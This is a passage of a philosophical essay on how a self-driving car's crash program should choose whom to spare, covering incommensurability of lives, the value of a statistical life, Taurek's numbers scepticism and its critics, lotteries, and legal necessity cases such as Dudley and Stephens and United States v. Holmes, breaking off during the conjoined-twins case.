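Against the vagueness view, Chang argues that people can settle a borderline case by decree. Once we agree to call a man with 400 hairs bald, no question about him remains, but tossing a coin to decide whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative seems to leave that question open. The argument is even stronger for lives. Ben's family would not accept that his death was less bad than Ana's just because a standards committee had stipulated it.

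None of these explanations settles the original Ana case, because saving four more people is not a small improvement. With enough extra salary, the legal career becomes better than the musical one, and both parity and vagueness allow this. Someone who thinks that Ana and Ben are on a par can consistently think that saving five people is better than saving one. To reject that conclusion, a critic needs a stricter kind of incomparability, on which nothing that other people gain can outweigh what Ana loses. *Who Is Afraid of Numbers?* (2008) discusses this view of persons and whether it was held by John Taurek, the philosopher best known for denying that numbers should decide such cases. The strict view is hard to accept because it applies to five thousand people as much as to five.

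### What a program should do when neither option is better

The car will hit somebody, so its programmer has to choose a rule even if the comparison between lives is unresolved. On Chang's account, a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable, so incomparability would leave the programmer without a justified choice. If the options were on a par, a justified choice would still be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one.

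Health services face a similar problem when they choose between treatments for different groups of patients. Anders Herlitz, in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, recommends combining principles about which outcomes are better with a procedure for deciding, and allows that the principles may leave some options incommensurable. A crash program could likewise first discard every manoeuvre that is worse than another available one, and then use a fixed procedure, such as a random draw, to choose among the rest.

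The order of the two steps matters. Suppose that one manoeuvre saves Ana, another saves Ben but breaks his wrist, and a third saves Ben unhurt. If the program drew lots among all three because Ana's rescue is incomparable with both of Ben's, it would needlessly break Ben's wrist in a third of cases. It should first rule out the second manoeuvre and then draw between the other two.

If saving Ana and saving the five are incomparable, the first step rules out neither, so the procedure determines whom the car saves. The procedure could be a random draw, which would give Ana an even chance, but it could also be "save the larger number". Incomparability is no objection to that rule, because it implies that saving the five is no worse than saving Ana. The manufacturer might choose the rule simply because anyone can check afterwards whether the car followed it.

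Even in its strict form, the conceptual reading removes one justification for the fewest-deaths rule but does not show that the rule is wrong, so critics who want to forbid the rule need the normative reading.

### What better sensors could supply

On the epistemic reading, the problem looks like one engineers could eventually solve. Santoni de Sio notes that insurers already use facts about people's age, occupation, health, finances and family to assess risks and set terms. A car could in principle use the same facts about the people in front of it, and process them at a moment when a human driver would be too frightened to think.

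More data of this kind would not settle how the program should use it. A health record may show that Ana can expect ten more years and Ben thirty, but not whether years are the right thing to count. Somebody would have to supply that standard from outside the data. On the conceptual reading, no such standard exists, so the extra information would be useless.

Sensors also can't detect the long-term effects of a policy. The legal scholar Ian Dennis points out that it is hard to weigh the lives saved by breaking a legal rule against the harm done to the rule itself, for example if people lose confidence in the law. Santoni de Sio adds that a program might make people feel less safe on the road, or harm a group whose members always come out worst in its calculations. These effects depend on how millions of people respond over many years. Unavoidable collisions are rare, so even a careful study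 might take a long time to find these effects.

Ordinary ignorance about which lives are worth more is much less of a problem for the fewest-deaths rule than it seems. Suppose that each person's life independently has a whole-number value from 1 to 9, with each value equally likely, and that these values can be added. Ana would then outweigh the five together in about one case in 6,300. Nobody can guarantee that any five lives are worth more than any one, but it would be foolish to program a car to act on such an unlikely possibility when the values are unknown.

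The range from 1 to 9 is arbitrary, and with a wider range Ana would outweigh the five more often. But even if a few people's lives were worth a thousand times as much as everyone else's, such a person would be five times as likely to be among the five as to be Ana. The epistemic objection is therefore mainly an objection to person-weighted rules, which can't be applied without knowing how much each person's life is worth. For someone who thinks that lives have values that add up, not knowing those values is a good reason to save the larger number.

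### Property, catastrophes and the limits of comparison

People already make some choices that seem to require a common measure for lives. One of the oldest is to sacrifice property to save lives. In a 1609 case discussed by Christie, a ferry barge was in danger of sinking in the Thames, and a passenger threw another man's belongings overboard to lighten it. The owner sued and lost. In a 1974 Texas case, a driver swerved on to private land to avoid an oncoming vehicle and did $270 worth of damage. He had to pay for it, but the court treated the swerve as permissible. These cases support letting a self-driving car hit a hedge to avoid a pedestrian.

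Such cases require a ranking but no common unit. In the 1950s, the English judge Patrick Devlin tried a case about a tanker whose crew had discharged oil to keep the ship from breaking up. He held that human safety "belongs to a different scale of values from the safety of property". He called the two "beyond comparison" and still concluded that one may damage property to save life, so he evidently meant that life always comes first. Christie makes the same assumption about a pilot who must choose between landing on smooth flower beds and on rough waste ground. On this view, the pilot should not consider the price of the flowers. That may be sound advice for the pilot, but it doesn't help with Ana, because a rule that puts lives above property cannot rank lives against each other.

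Catastrophes provide a second apparent counterexample. The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that one may not torture a person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. If saving a thousand lives can outweigh the torture of one person, it seems the two must be comparable. They might then be comparable at lower numbers too, since it would be odd if lowering the number saved by one, from 1,000 to 999 or from 999 to 998, suddenly made comparison impossible.

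But Moore's threshold is the point at which a prohibition gives way. Someone can be certain that two deaths are worse than one person's suffering and still refuse to torture one person to save two, so that refusal doesn't show that the values can't be compared. The exception does show that very few people hold the strict view that no number of lives could outweigh one. Even so, international human rights law matches their view on torture, which it forbids in all circumstances. The exception is also of little practical use to a carmaker, because it is hard to think of a crash in which an ordinary car could save a thousand people by hitting one person.

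### A price for small risks

Governments sometimes refuse to spend more on road safety, which they could never do if lives always came before property. Many of them decide when to refuse by using a figure called the value of a statistical life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) currently sets the figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. By that standard, a crash barrier expected to prevent one death would justify a cost of $10 million, but it would need other benefits to justify $20 million.

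The figure comes from economists' studies of how much people will pay, or how much pay they will give up, to reduce a small risk of dying. Nobody is asked what a life is worth, although the result looks like exactly the common measure that the critics say is impossible. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a risk of one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million for a change that prevents one death on average. That total is the value of a statistical life. The department's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) based its estimate of $9.1 million for 2012 on a review of recent studies. The department has since adjusted that estimate for changes in prices and real incomes.

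The figure describes a rate at which people exchange money for small changes in their own safety, not a person's worth. It rose by 56% between 2012 and 2025 because prices and incomes rose, which does not mean that Americans' lives became worth more. The rate also does not hold for large risks. A person who would accept $142 to run a one in 100,000 risk of death would not accept $7.1 million for an even chance of death, or $14.2 million for certain death.

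The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long valued a human life at around $11.7 million, according to The Independent's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life* (2026). In January 2026, it stopped putting a monetary value on the lives saved by rules on fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the agency considered its past valuations too uncertain. This is the epistemic objection, because the agency doubted only the methods for quantifying the benefit and did not deny, as Great Lakes Now notes, that the pollution shortens lives.

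The agency still has to decide how much pollution to allow, and it still calculates what the rules cost companies. A calculation that includes those costs but leaves out the deaths avoided gives those deaths no weight. Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, described this as using a zero value for expected lives saved. In comments to the insurance news site Carrier Management (2026), he warned that abandoning such statistics would undermine the case for all health, safety and environmental regulation. A carmaker that refused to compare deaths because the comparison was too uncertain would be in a similar position, since its cars would still have to steer one way or the other.

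American road planners still use the transport department's official figure to trade money against small risks. This disproves the claim that deaths and money can never share a scale, but it does much less to support a crash program. The fewest-deaths rule does not use a price, because it compares deaths only with other deaths. The $14.2 million figure also comes from studies of people deciding about small risks to themselves, whereas the program makes Ana's death certain, for the benefit of other people.

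## Whether equal worth means that more people count for more

The fewest-deaths rule has an obvious advantage over person-weighted rules because it ranks nobody. If Ana swapped places with one of the five, the car would still turn left and kill whoever now stood there, regardless of that person's age or social status. Its defenders say that when a car has to hit somebody, treating people as equals means ignoring who they are. Some philosophers accept that all people have equal worth but deny that five people therefore count for more than one.

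### Five deaths as the greater evil

The usual argument for the rule is that it picks the lesser evil. It has three steps:

1. Each person's death is an evil, and no one's death is a greater evil than anyone else's.
2. Five deaths are therefore a greater evil than one.
3. When every option brings about some evil, one should choose the option that brings about the least.

The bioethicist John Harris, who later attacked the Moral Machine, argued in 1975 that when people cannot protect a good completely, they should protect as much of it as they can. This supports the third step, because it gives a reason to program cars to spare as many people as possible when they cannot spare everyone.

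The argument needs a limit, because otherwise it would also allow Foot's judge to have an innocent man executed to save five hostages. Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them provides one. But it also lets someone who puts the program in the bystander's position accept that five deaths are worse than one and still object to the left turn.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether five deaths must be worse than one if each death is equally bad. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, gave the best-known argument that they must: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." On this view, if each of the five matters as much as Ana, a program that treated their five deaths as no worse than hers would seem to leave four people out.

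### Losses to someone

Parfit was replying to *Should the numbers count?* (Taurek 1977), which describes six people who will die without a drug. One of them needs the whole supply, and each of the others needs only a fifth of it. Taurek denies that the drug's owner has to give it to the five.

Otsuka (2004), in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, uses the term "numbers sceptics" for people who deny that one must save a larger group merely because it is larger. They need not be sceptical about morality in general. The sceptics Otsuka describes agree that one must save somebody if it takes little sacrifice, and that one must not save only one person when one could save that person and another as well. They reject a duty to save more people only when doing so means abandoning somebody else.

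Taurek's main reason is that a loss is always a loss to someone. If the car goes straight, each of the five loses a life, but nobody loses five lives. "Suffering is not additive in this way," Taurek writes, and many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. Taurek is unwilling to call either outcome worse without saying for whom.

A museum that loses five paintings in a fire can add up its losses, because it bears all of them. If the five people on the road die, no one bears all five losses. Taurek thinks that counting lives treats people like a stock of valuable objects, and doubts that he would care much about preserving them if that were all they were. He cares about people because what happens to them matters so much to them.

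Sanders (1988), in *Why the Numbers Should Sometimes Count*, tests this reasoning on a case where a rescuer can save either a planet of ten billion people or a capsule holding one person. Nobody on the planet would lose more than the person in the capsule, so if losses do not add up across people, the rescuer should toss a coin. Sanders thinks that numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive.

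The planet example makes Taurek's conclusion hard to believe, but it does not identify a mistake in his argument. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) comes closer. It grants that no one's loss is greater when more people suffer the same loss, but asks why the additional people's losses should count for nothing. This objection seems right. Nobody suffers five deaths, so that cannot be why the car should spare the five. But each of the five still has their own reason to want the car to turn, and Taurek has not shown that four of those reasons make no difference to what it should do.

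Taurek also argues from friendship. Suppose the person who needs the whole dose is David, whom the drug's owner knows and likes. Taurek thinks the owner may give it to David simply because the owner cares more about him, not because friends have a special duty to each other. Spiegel (2025), in *The Possibility of a General Theory of Normativity*, reconstructs the argument as a refutation by contradiction. If there were a duty to save the five, mere fondness could not cancel it. But saving David is permissible, so there is no such duty.

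Parfit discusses a related argument about a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. The owner of the arm would be allowed to save it, and Taurek holds that other people ought to do whatever the owner ought to do. Parfit asks whether the owner's position might differ from everyone else's, and an obvious possible difference is that the arm belongs to the owner. People may be allowed to favour themselves and their friends without strangers being allowed to do it for them. The manufacturer of a self-driving car is a stranger to everyone in the road, so we can infer little about what its program should do from David's case or the arm case.

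Elizabeth Anscombe had taken a milder position in 1967, in a short reply to Foot called *Who is Wronged?* She denied that a rescuer must save five strangers rather than one, but allowed that someone could intelligibly save the five because there are more of them. The question of who is wronged has a different answer for a car, because it runs people over rather than just failing to rescue them. Each person it hits has a complaint, so five people have one if it goes straight on, compared with one person if it goes left. But a numbers sceptic will also refuse to add up complaints.

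Kieran Setiya defended a similar permission in 2014 by appealing to love. He thinks that anyone can reasonably love any other person as irreplaceable, and that the reason to favour a loved one is that person's humanity, which strangers also have. A rescuer may therefore save one stranger instead of several. But Setiya says that an impartial stranger, who gives equal weight to everyone's interests, would save the greater number because this meets more needs. A crash program doesn't love anyone, and most people would want it to behave like the impartial stranger.

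### Majorities and vetoes

Both sides claim that their view is the one that treats people as equals. Taurek compares a policy of saving the many to saving people in order of IQ. In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) uses voting theory to argue that equality favours neither side.

Imagine that the six people in the Ana case vote on where the car should go, and that each votes to survive. Five vote for left, and Ana votes for straight on. Under simple majority rule, left wins. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for choices between two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

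- **Anonymity:** swapping the names on the ballots never changes the result.
- **Neutrality:** neither option has an advantage, so if every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too.
- **Decisiveness:** the rule always produces a result, even if the result is a tie.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins.

When everybody faces death, the fewest-deaths rule selects the manoeuvre that the majority would choose. The rule is anonymous, meaning that swapping two people's ballots never changes the result, and in this sense it ranks nobody. A person-weighted rule is not anonymous. If Ana has weight 6 and everyone else has weight 1, the car spares whichever side she is on, so swapping her ballot with that of someone on the other side changes the result.

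Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if every voter prefers it. Ana's vote can stop the other five from winning, and any one of the five can stop her. The result is a tie, so the rescuer may save either side. Everyone's veto is equally strong, so unanimity rule is anonymous as well. It isn't responsive, because adding a sixth or a sixtieth person to the five would not break the tie.

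Muñoz also considers supermajority rules, which resemble the view that numbers matter only when the difference is large enough. The table applies each kind of rule to the Ana case.

| Voting rule | Corresponding view | Anonymous? | Does one extra person always break a tie? | Whom the car spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | fewest-deaths rule | yes | yes | the five |
| Unanimity | Taurek's view | yes | no | either side |
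| Two-thirds majority | moderate scepticism | yes | no | the five |
| Weighted votes | person-weighted rule | no | yes | depends on the weights |

If "each counts for one" means anonymity, Parfit's conclusion follows only if one also assumes responsiveness, and Muñoz can find no argument that equality requires responsiveness. Taurek's comparison with IQ fails too, because saving people in order of IQ violates anonymity, while counting them does not. Muñoz still finds Taurek's view extreme, "bordering on incredible", and thinks only that nobody has refuted it from premises a sceptic would have to accept.

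Defenders of the fewest-deaths rule can therefore truthfully say that it treats people as equals, but not that every other rule fails to. Requiring unanimity does have a practical disadvantage in a car, though. A veto in a parliament normally leaves the existing law in place, but the car keeps moving while Ana vetoes turning and the five veto staying in lane. If the programmer made staying in lane the default, Ana's veto would block the turn and the car would kill the five. If neither direction is the default, the unanimity rule doesn't settle what the car should do, and the programmer needs another way to decide.

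### The extra person

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have argued for responsiveness directly. In the variant of the Ana case, the car must hit either Ana or Ben, and their claims balance. If a third person, Carl, is beside Ben, a program that still tosses a coin does what it would have done without him. Carl can complain that his life made no difference to its decision. Kamm thinks that equal treatment requires counting each person's preference, and that a preference does not count if it makes no difference to the decision. The program should therefore spare Ben and Carl.

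Muñoz points out that Kamm cannot mean that each preference must always make a difference. In the original Ana case, a car that follows the fewest-deaths rule goes left whether or not Ana is there. On Taurek's view, her presence matters, because it turns a clear case for going left into a tie. Majority rule gives people more power to break ties, while unanimity rule gives them more power to create ties, and Muñoz asks why equality should favour the power to break ties. A defender of Kamm could say that Ana's claim would have been decisive if the other votes had been evenly divided, but a sceptic can say that Carl's would have been decisive if everyone else had agreed with him.

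The argument was attractive because it seemed to justify saving the larger number without adding claims together. Otsuka objected in 2000 that it does add them. Carl's claim is no stronger than Ana's, and by itself it would only balance hers. It tips the scales because Ben's claim is already on the same side, so Ben's and Carl's claims together outweigh Ana's. Otsuka is not a numbers sceptic, and objects only that anyone who wants to save the greater number will probably have to defend aggregation openly.

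Doggett (2009), in *What is Wrong with Kamm's and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, goes further and argues that saving the few is fair even by Kamm's and Scanlon's own standards. Otsuka's objection weakens the case for the fewest-deaths rule more, because a manufacturer that wants to avoid adding lives together might have hoped to rely on the tie-breaking argument.

Another difficulty is that not everything should break a tie. In a case of Kamm's, a rescuer can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Few people think the sore throat should decide who lives. Bourguignon and Mossé explain in *How to Count Sore Throats* that letting it decide would deprive the first person of the 50% chance of living that a coin toss would have given them, and that no number of sore throats outweighs such a chance. Carl's life, unlike a sore throat,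 is clearly weighty enough to matter. A programmer who accepts this can let extra deaths break ties and ignore minor injuries, as the fewest-deaths rule does.

### Swapping one life for another

Kamm has a second argument. Suppose that the car has three possible manoeuvres. One spares only Ana, one spares only Ben, and one spares both Ben and Carl. Then:

1. Sparing Ben and Carl is better than sparing Ben alone, since it is better for Carl and worse for nobody.
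2. Sparing Ben alone is exactly as good as sparing Ana alone.
3. So sparing Ben and Carl is better than sparing Ana alone.

No step involves a total. The first relies on the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. The second relies on the idea that which particular person survives makes no difference to an outcome's value. The conclusion then follows by putting Ana in Ben's place, just as someone taller than Ben must be taller than anyone of Ben's height.

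Muñoz thinks that Taurek should reject the second step, which treats Ben's survival as a perfect substitute for Ana's, as two five-dollar bills are for a ten. A sceptic can say that Ana's survival and Ben's are on a par, in Chang's sense, because neither loss is worse but they are losses to different people. Sparing Carl as well as Ben is then better than sparing Ben alone, but not better than sparing Ana. The same was true of mending Ben's wrist in the small-improvement argument. Kamm and Parfit themselves came to regard different people's lives as on a par, or something close to it, so they could not easily insist that lives are interchangeable.

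This reply implies that "at least as good as" is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. For Taurek, sparing Ben is at least as good as sparing Ana, and sparing Ana is at least as good as sparing Ben and Carl. If the relation were transitive, sparing Ben alone would be at least as good as sparing Ben and Carl, which even Taurek denies.

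The philosopher Weyma Lübbe tried to remove the conflict by denying that sparing Ben alone ties with sparing Ana. She argued that someone who spares only Ben when they could also have spared Carl lets Carl die needlessly, while someone who spares Ana could not have spared the others as well. Sparing Ben alone therefore ranks below both sparing Ana and sparing Ben and Carl together, and the ranking is consistent.

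Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, raises several objections to Lübbe's view. Suppose that a drug could save a hundred people, or only 99 of them, or one other person who needs the whole supply. On Lübbe's view, saving the 99 is worse than saving the one, because one of the hundred dies needlessly. That is odd even for someone who thinks the number of lives saved doesn't matter. It also fits badly with Taurek's demand to know for whom an outcome is worse, since a needless death is no worse for the person who dies than an unavoidable one.

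The view also fails in a more complicated case. Three people each need a third of the drug, and another pair each need half. Saving just one of the three and saving just one of the pair both waste some of the drug and let someone die needlessly. The first option lets two people die needlessly and the second only one, but a numbers sceptic cannot appeal to that difference, so the options tie. For the same reason, saving one of the pair ties with saving two of the three. But saving two of the three is better than saving one of them and letting the other die, so transitivity fails again, and this time Lübbe's distinction does not help.

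Muñoz concludes that Taurek has to give up transitivity, and describes two ways to do so coherently. One, based on work by Alex Friedman, lets an option's value change depending on what it is compared to. Sparing Ben alone could score 1 when compared with sparing both Ben and Carl, because it needlessly abandons Carl, but 2 when compared with sparing Ana. Muñoz thinks this fits Taurek's view poorly, because Ana's survival and Ben's still get the same score, as though they were interchangeable.

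The other way gives each option a separate score for each person. With Ana's score first, then Ben's, then Carl's, the three options look like this:

- sparing Ana: $(1, 0, 0)$
- sparing Ben: $(0, 1, 0)$
- sparing Ben and Carl: $(0, 1, 1)$

One list is better than another if it is higher in at least one place and lower in none. The third list is better than the second, but neither is better or worse than the first. These rankings match Taurek's judgements exactly, and the rule never produces a cycle in which every option is worse than another.

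Failures of transitivity of this kind also occur in ordinary choices, such as those between careers or drinks. In those choices, a large enough improvement to one option makes it better than the other. Taurek's view is stranger because even if 99 people were added to Ben's side, sparing everyone on that side would still be no better than sparing Ana.

A moderate version avoids that result. Muñoz suggests that option $x$ should also beat option $y$ when its scores add up to more by some margin $m$:

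$$\sum_i x_i > m + \sum_i y_i.$$

With a margin of 2, the car may spare either Ana or the pair, because 2 is not greater than 3. In the original Ana case, it must spare the five, because 5 is greater than 3. Any margin below 4 gives the same answer in that case as the fewest-deaths rule. The formula will not satisfy a strict sceptic, because it adds lives up and any exact margin would be arbitrary.

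Otsuka argues that a numbers sceptic who also cares about how badly each person is harmed faces a problem worse than a failure of transitivity. Four people are paralysed in all four limbs, and a doctor has three pills. For three of the patients, one pill restores both arms, and further pills do nothing. For the fourth, one pill restores an arm, two restore both arms, and three restore both arms and a leg. Suppose the doctor plans to give all three pills to the fourth patient. If the doctor moves one pill to another patient, the fourth patient loses the use of one limb and the other patient gains the use of two, so the doctor should move it. The same is true of the remaining two pills, so each of the other three patients ends up with one.

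But giving all three pills to the fourth patient would restore three limbs to one person, while the present plan restores at most two to anyone. A sceptic who refuses to add up different people's gains will therefore prefer to give the fourth patient everything. That is the plan the doctor started with, so whatever the doctor does, the sceptic prefers something else.

Kirsten Meyer replied that when two people are equally badly off and both stand to gain something serious, neither has a stronger claim merely because one would gain more. Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, finds this implausible when the difference is large, giving the example of two people falling into volcanoes, one of whom would suffer far more in the lava. Taurek avoids Otsuka's circle more drastically, by denying that one person's death is worse than another person's losing an arm. None of this counts against scepticism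 in the Ana case, where each person stands to lose the same thing, but it would matter for a program that also weighed injuries.

### Fair shares and fair chances

In 2006, Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman used Taurek's own concern for fairness against him. In their example, a sergeant can send armour to only one of two outposts under fire. One soldier is at the first and five are at the second, and anyone without armour will die. They argue that the sergeant should give armour to everybody if there is enough, and otherwise come as close to that equal distribution as possible, which means sending it to the five.

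Whether sparing the five is closer to equality than sparing Ana depends on how one measures inequality. If we write 1 for each person who survives and 0 for each who dies, with Ana first, sparing Ana gives $(1,0,0,0,0,0)$ and sparing the five gives $(0,1,1,1,1,1)$. Both have a variance of 5/36. Muñoz notes that the sum of the differences between every pair of people is also the same, since each outcome has five unequal pairs.

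Measures based on shares give a different answer. Ana has 100% of the benefit if she survives, while the five have 20% each if they do. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person in a large group has everything. It is about 0.83 if the car spares Ana and 0.17 if it spares the five. A fair-minded person might therefore prefer to spare the five without adding up any losses. With 100 people on one side and 101 on the other, the coefficient is nearly the same whichever group the car spares, so the same person might prefer to give everyone an equal chance.

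The problem with this argument is that a car distributes deaths as well as survival. If we write 1 for each death instead, the coefficients swap. Killing Ana gives 0.83, because one person bears the whole burden, while killing the five gives 0.17, because the burden is spread widely. The measure therefore favours sparing the five if we count survivors and killing them if we count deaths, which makes it a poor basis for a crash program. Someone could insist on measuring survival, but would need a reason that does not already assume that more survivors are better. Perfect equality is no guide either, because the car could achieve it by killing all six.

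Fairness can also mean giving people equal chances. Taurek says he would toss a coin to decide which group to save, because this seems to him the best way to express equal concern for each person. Many readers take him to mean that everyone must do the same. Muñoz reads him more modestly, as saying that tossing a coin expresses equal concern best but that a rescuer may also save either group without tossing one.

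A weighted lottery is a compromise between counting and tossing a coin, giving the larger group a better chance without making its rescue certain. *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* defends such lotteries against the charge that they are unfair. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe them as balancing two demands of fairness and as somewhat sensitive to numbers.

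Jens Timmermann has proposed a version that never compares the sizes of the groups. In the Ana case, the software would draw one of the six people at random and steer so as to spare that person. If it drew one of the five, the other four would survive as well, because sparing them costs nobody anything further. Each of the five then has a 5/6 chance of surviving and Ana has 1/6. The average number of survivors is

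$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 5 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 1 = \tfrac{13}{3} \approx 4.33.$$

| Method | Ana's chance of surviving | Chance for each of the five | Average number of survivors | Expected deaths in 100 such crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest-deaths rule | 0 | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Lottery weighted by group size | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 4.33 | about 167 |
| Coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 300 |

A strict numbers sceptic will not accept that 300 deaths are a greater loss than 100, so the last column cannot refute the coin. But it does make plain what a manufacturer would have to defend in public. Ana, for her part, gets something from the coin only if a chance of surviving is worth having even when she loses the toss. Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman deny that a chance of a good is itself a good. If they are right, a lottery gives the losers nothing. (Whether everyone would have agreed to counting before they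 knew where they would be standing is a separate argument.)

*Counting Years of Life* (2026) suggests that a numbers sceptic could avoid Taurek's most implausible conclusions by considering how many years each person can expect to live instead of counting people. In a crash program, this would bring back the argument from lost years and the unequal weights that the fewest-deaths rule avoids.

A programmer does not have to settle this dispute before choosing a rule. On Muñoz's reading of Taurek, the rescuer may save the many, so Taurek would not forbid a manufacturer to install the fewest-deaths rule, though he would deny that it shows equal concern. In *Never Just Save the Few*, Sung (2022) argues that even someone almost completely persuaded by the sceptics should not simply save the smaller group. Sparing the five is the safer choice because it is permissible whether or not the sceptics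 are right, while sparing Ana is permissible only if they are.

That reasoning rules out a program that always spares Ana, but not a lottery. A programmer who thinks that fairness may require equal chances, but also that numbers may matter, risks acting wrongly whether the program saves the larger number or tosses a coin. The choice is between giving Ana an even chance of surviving and saving two more people on average.

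## What courts have said about killing one person to save others

Whatever the programmer chooses, someone has decided in advance that a car may kill a person, and that decision may be a crime even if it is morally defensible. Courts have rarely ruled on killing one person to save others. When they have, some judges have said much the same as the critics who hold that nobody may trade one person's right to life against another's. Santoni de Sio used these rulings as a guide to programming cars because neither philosophers nor the public could agree on one.

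### Why an excuse is not enough

The relevant defence is necessity, the claim that a normally forbidden act was lawful because it prevented a greater evil. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of defence, justifications and excuses. Someone who kills an attacker in self-defence has a justification, because they did nothing wrong in the circumstances. A bank clerk who hands over the bank's money at gunpoint has an excuse, because they did something wrong but are not to blame for it.

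Some courts have treated necessity as an excuse, reasoning that extreme danger overpowers a person's will. Lord Justice Brooke, one of three judges in the Court of Appeal's *In re A (Children)* (2001), reviewed several English cases of this kind. In one, a driver had mounted the pavement to escape a gang of youths who were threatening to kill him. An excuse like his might cover a driver's reflex, but the engineers who write a crash program would need a justification instead, because nothing has overpowered their will.

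English law leaves some room for a defence of necessity. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, observed in 1993 that some defendants claim they acted rightly, perhaps after careful thought, because they prevented more harm than they caused. This differs from pleading irresistible pressure. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen had set three conditions for necessity: the act had to be needed to avoid an "inevitable and irreparable evil", it had to go no further than was reasonably necessary, and the evil it inflicted could not be out of proportion to the evil it avoided. If five deaths are a greater evil than one, turning left in the Ana case seems to meet all three conditions. But courts have been far more cautious about accepting the defence when the act kills someone.

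### The cabin boy

In July 1884 four English sailors were adrift in an open boat after losing their yacht in a storm. They had no water and had brought no food except two tins of turnips. On the twentieth day, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the cabin boy, 17-year-old Richard Parker, for food. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and that Parker, who was much weaker, would probably have died first. It left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder.

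In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), Lord Coleridge and four other judges of the England and Wales High Court unanimously decided that two starving sailors had committed murder when they killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, for food. Coleridge asked "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" and whether it should be strength, intellect or something else. He also asked who should judge whether a killing was necessary, since the defence would leave that to the person who stood to gain from it. The sailors had picked the youngest and weakest, and Coleridge saw no greater need to kill Parker than to kill one of the men.

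Coleridge's first question raises the incommensurability objection, but it counts most heavily against person-weighted rules, because the fewest-deaths rule ignores strength and intellect. His second question has less force against a programmer, who is usually nowhere near the crash, than against a manufacturer that protects its own passengers because they are its customers.

One person died and three survived, but Coleridge did not count this in the sailors' favour. Even someone who thinks that three lives outweigh one would need a reason for choosing Parker, because any of the four could have served as food for the others. The Ana case differs because only her death would spare the five, so nobody has to select her from a group.

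### The longboat

The American ship *William Brown* hit an iceberg in 1841 on its way from Liverpool to Philadelphia. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, 31 passengers went down with the ship, while the crew and the other passengers escaped in two boats. The larger boat was leaking and overloaded. When the sea grew rough about a day later, the crew threw 16 passengers (14 according to Santoni de Sio) overboard, but no crew members. A passing ship rescued everyone else the next morning.

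Alexander Holmes, the only one of these crewmen whom the authorities could find in Philadelphia, stood trial for manslaughter in *United States v. Holmes* (1842). A prosecutor told the jury that the law regards every life as equal in value. He concluded from this that the crew had no right to sacrifice anyone without warning, consultation or the drawing of lots, not that they should have saved as many people as possible. The defence replied that nobody draws lots at midnight in a sinking boat. It added that the crew had spared the women and kept husbands and wives together, and that this was more humane than leaving the choice to chance.

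Justice Henry Baldwin told the jury that two people who owe each other no special duty may struggle for the only means of safety, and that neither commits a crime by surviving. But sailors, he said, owe a duty to their passengers. The boat had to keep enough sailors to navigate it, but the rest could not save themselves at the passengers' expense. Baldwin said that people in equal positions should have equal chances, and he discussed drawing lots as the fairest way to choose. The jury convicted Holmes but asked for mercy, and Baldwin sentenced him to six months in prison and a $20 fine.

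Baldwin accepted that some people might have to die so that others could live. Holmes was guilty because the crew had sacrificed people to whom they owed a duty. The judges in the cabin boy's case thought Holmes's conviction was correct but called the reliance on a ballot "somewhat strange". One court therefore gave some support to the lottery that some philosophers recommend for choosing between Ana and the five, while the other gave it very little.

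A carmaker's customers resemble the ship's passengers because both paid to be carried safely. But Santoni de Sio points out that everyone in the longboat was either crew or passenger. A car can also hit people outside it, and Baldwin's reasoning gives no ranking for them.

### The conjoined twins

In August 2000 a woman in Manchester gave birth to twin girls joined at the pelvis. The Court of Appeal called them Jodie and Mary to protect the family. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so Jodie's heart pumped blood for both. The doctors expected Jodie's heart to fail within three to six months, or perhaps a little later, and both girls would die. If surgeons separated them, Mary would die within minutes.

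Santoni de Sio gives Jodie's chance of surviving the operation as 94%, while the philosopher Geoff Keeling gives it as 90%. The judgment supports the higher figure, since the Manchester team put her risk of dying in planned surgery at about 6%. Specialists at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, put the risk at 1–2%. They also thought the twins might live together for many months or even a few years, but not in the long term.

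The parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused to let the surgeons kill one daughter to save the other. The hospital asked the courts for permission, and all three appeal judges granted it, though for different reasons.

- Lord Justice Ward held that the twins' lives were equal in value, so that their rights to life balanced. The doctors had conflicting duties to the two girls and could not fulfil both, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He also compared the operation to self-defence, because Mary's dependence on Jodie's heart was killing Jodie.
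- Lord Justice Brooke held that the case met Stephen's three conditions for necessity. The ruling on the cabin boy did not prevent this, because Mary was going to die soon whatever anyone did.
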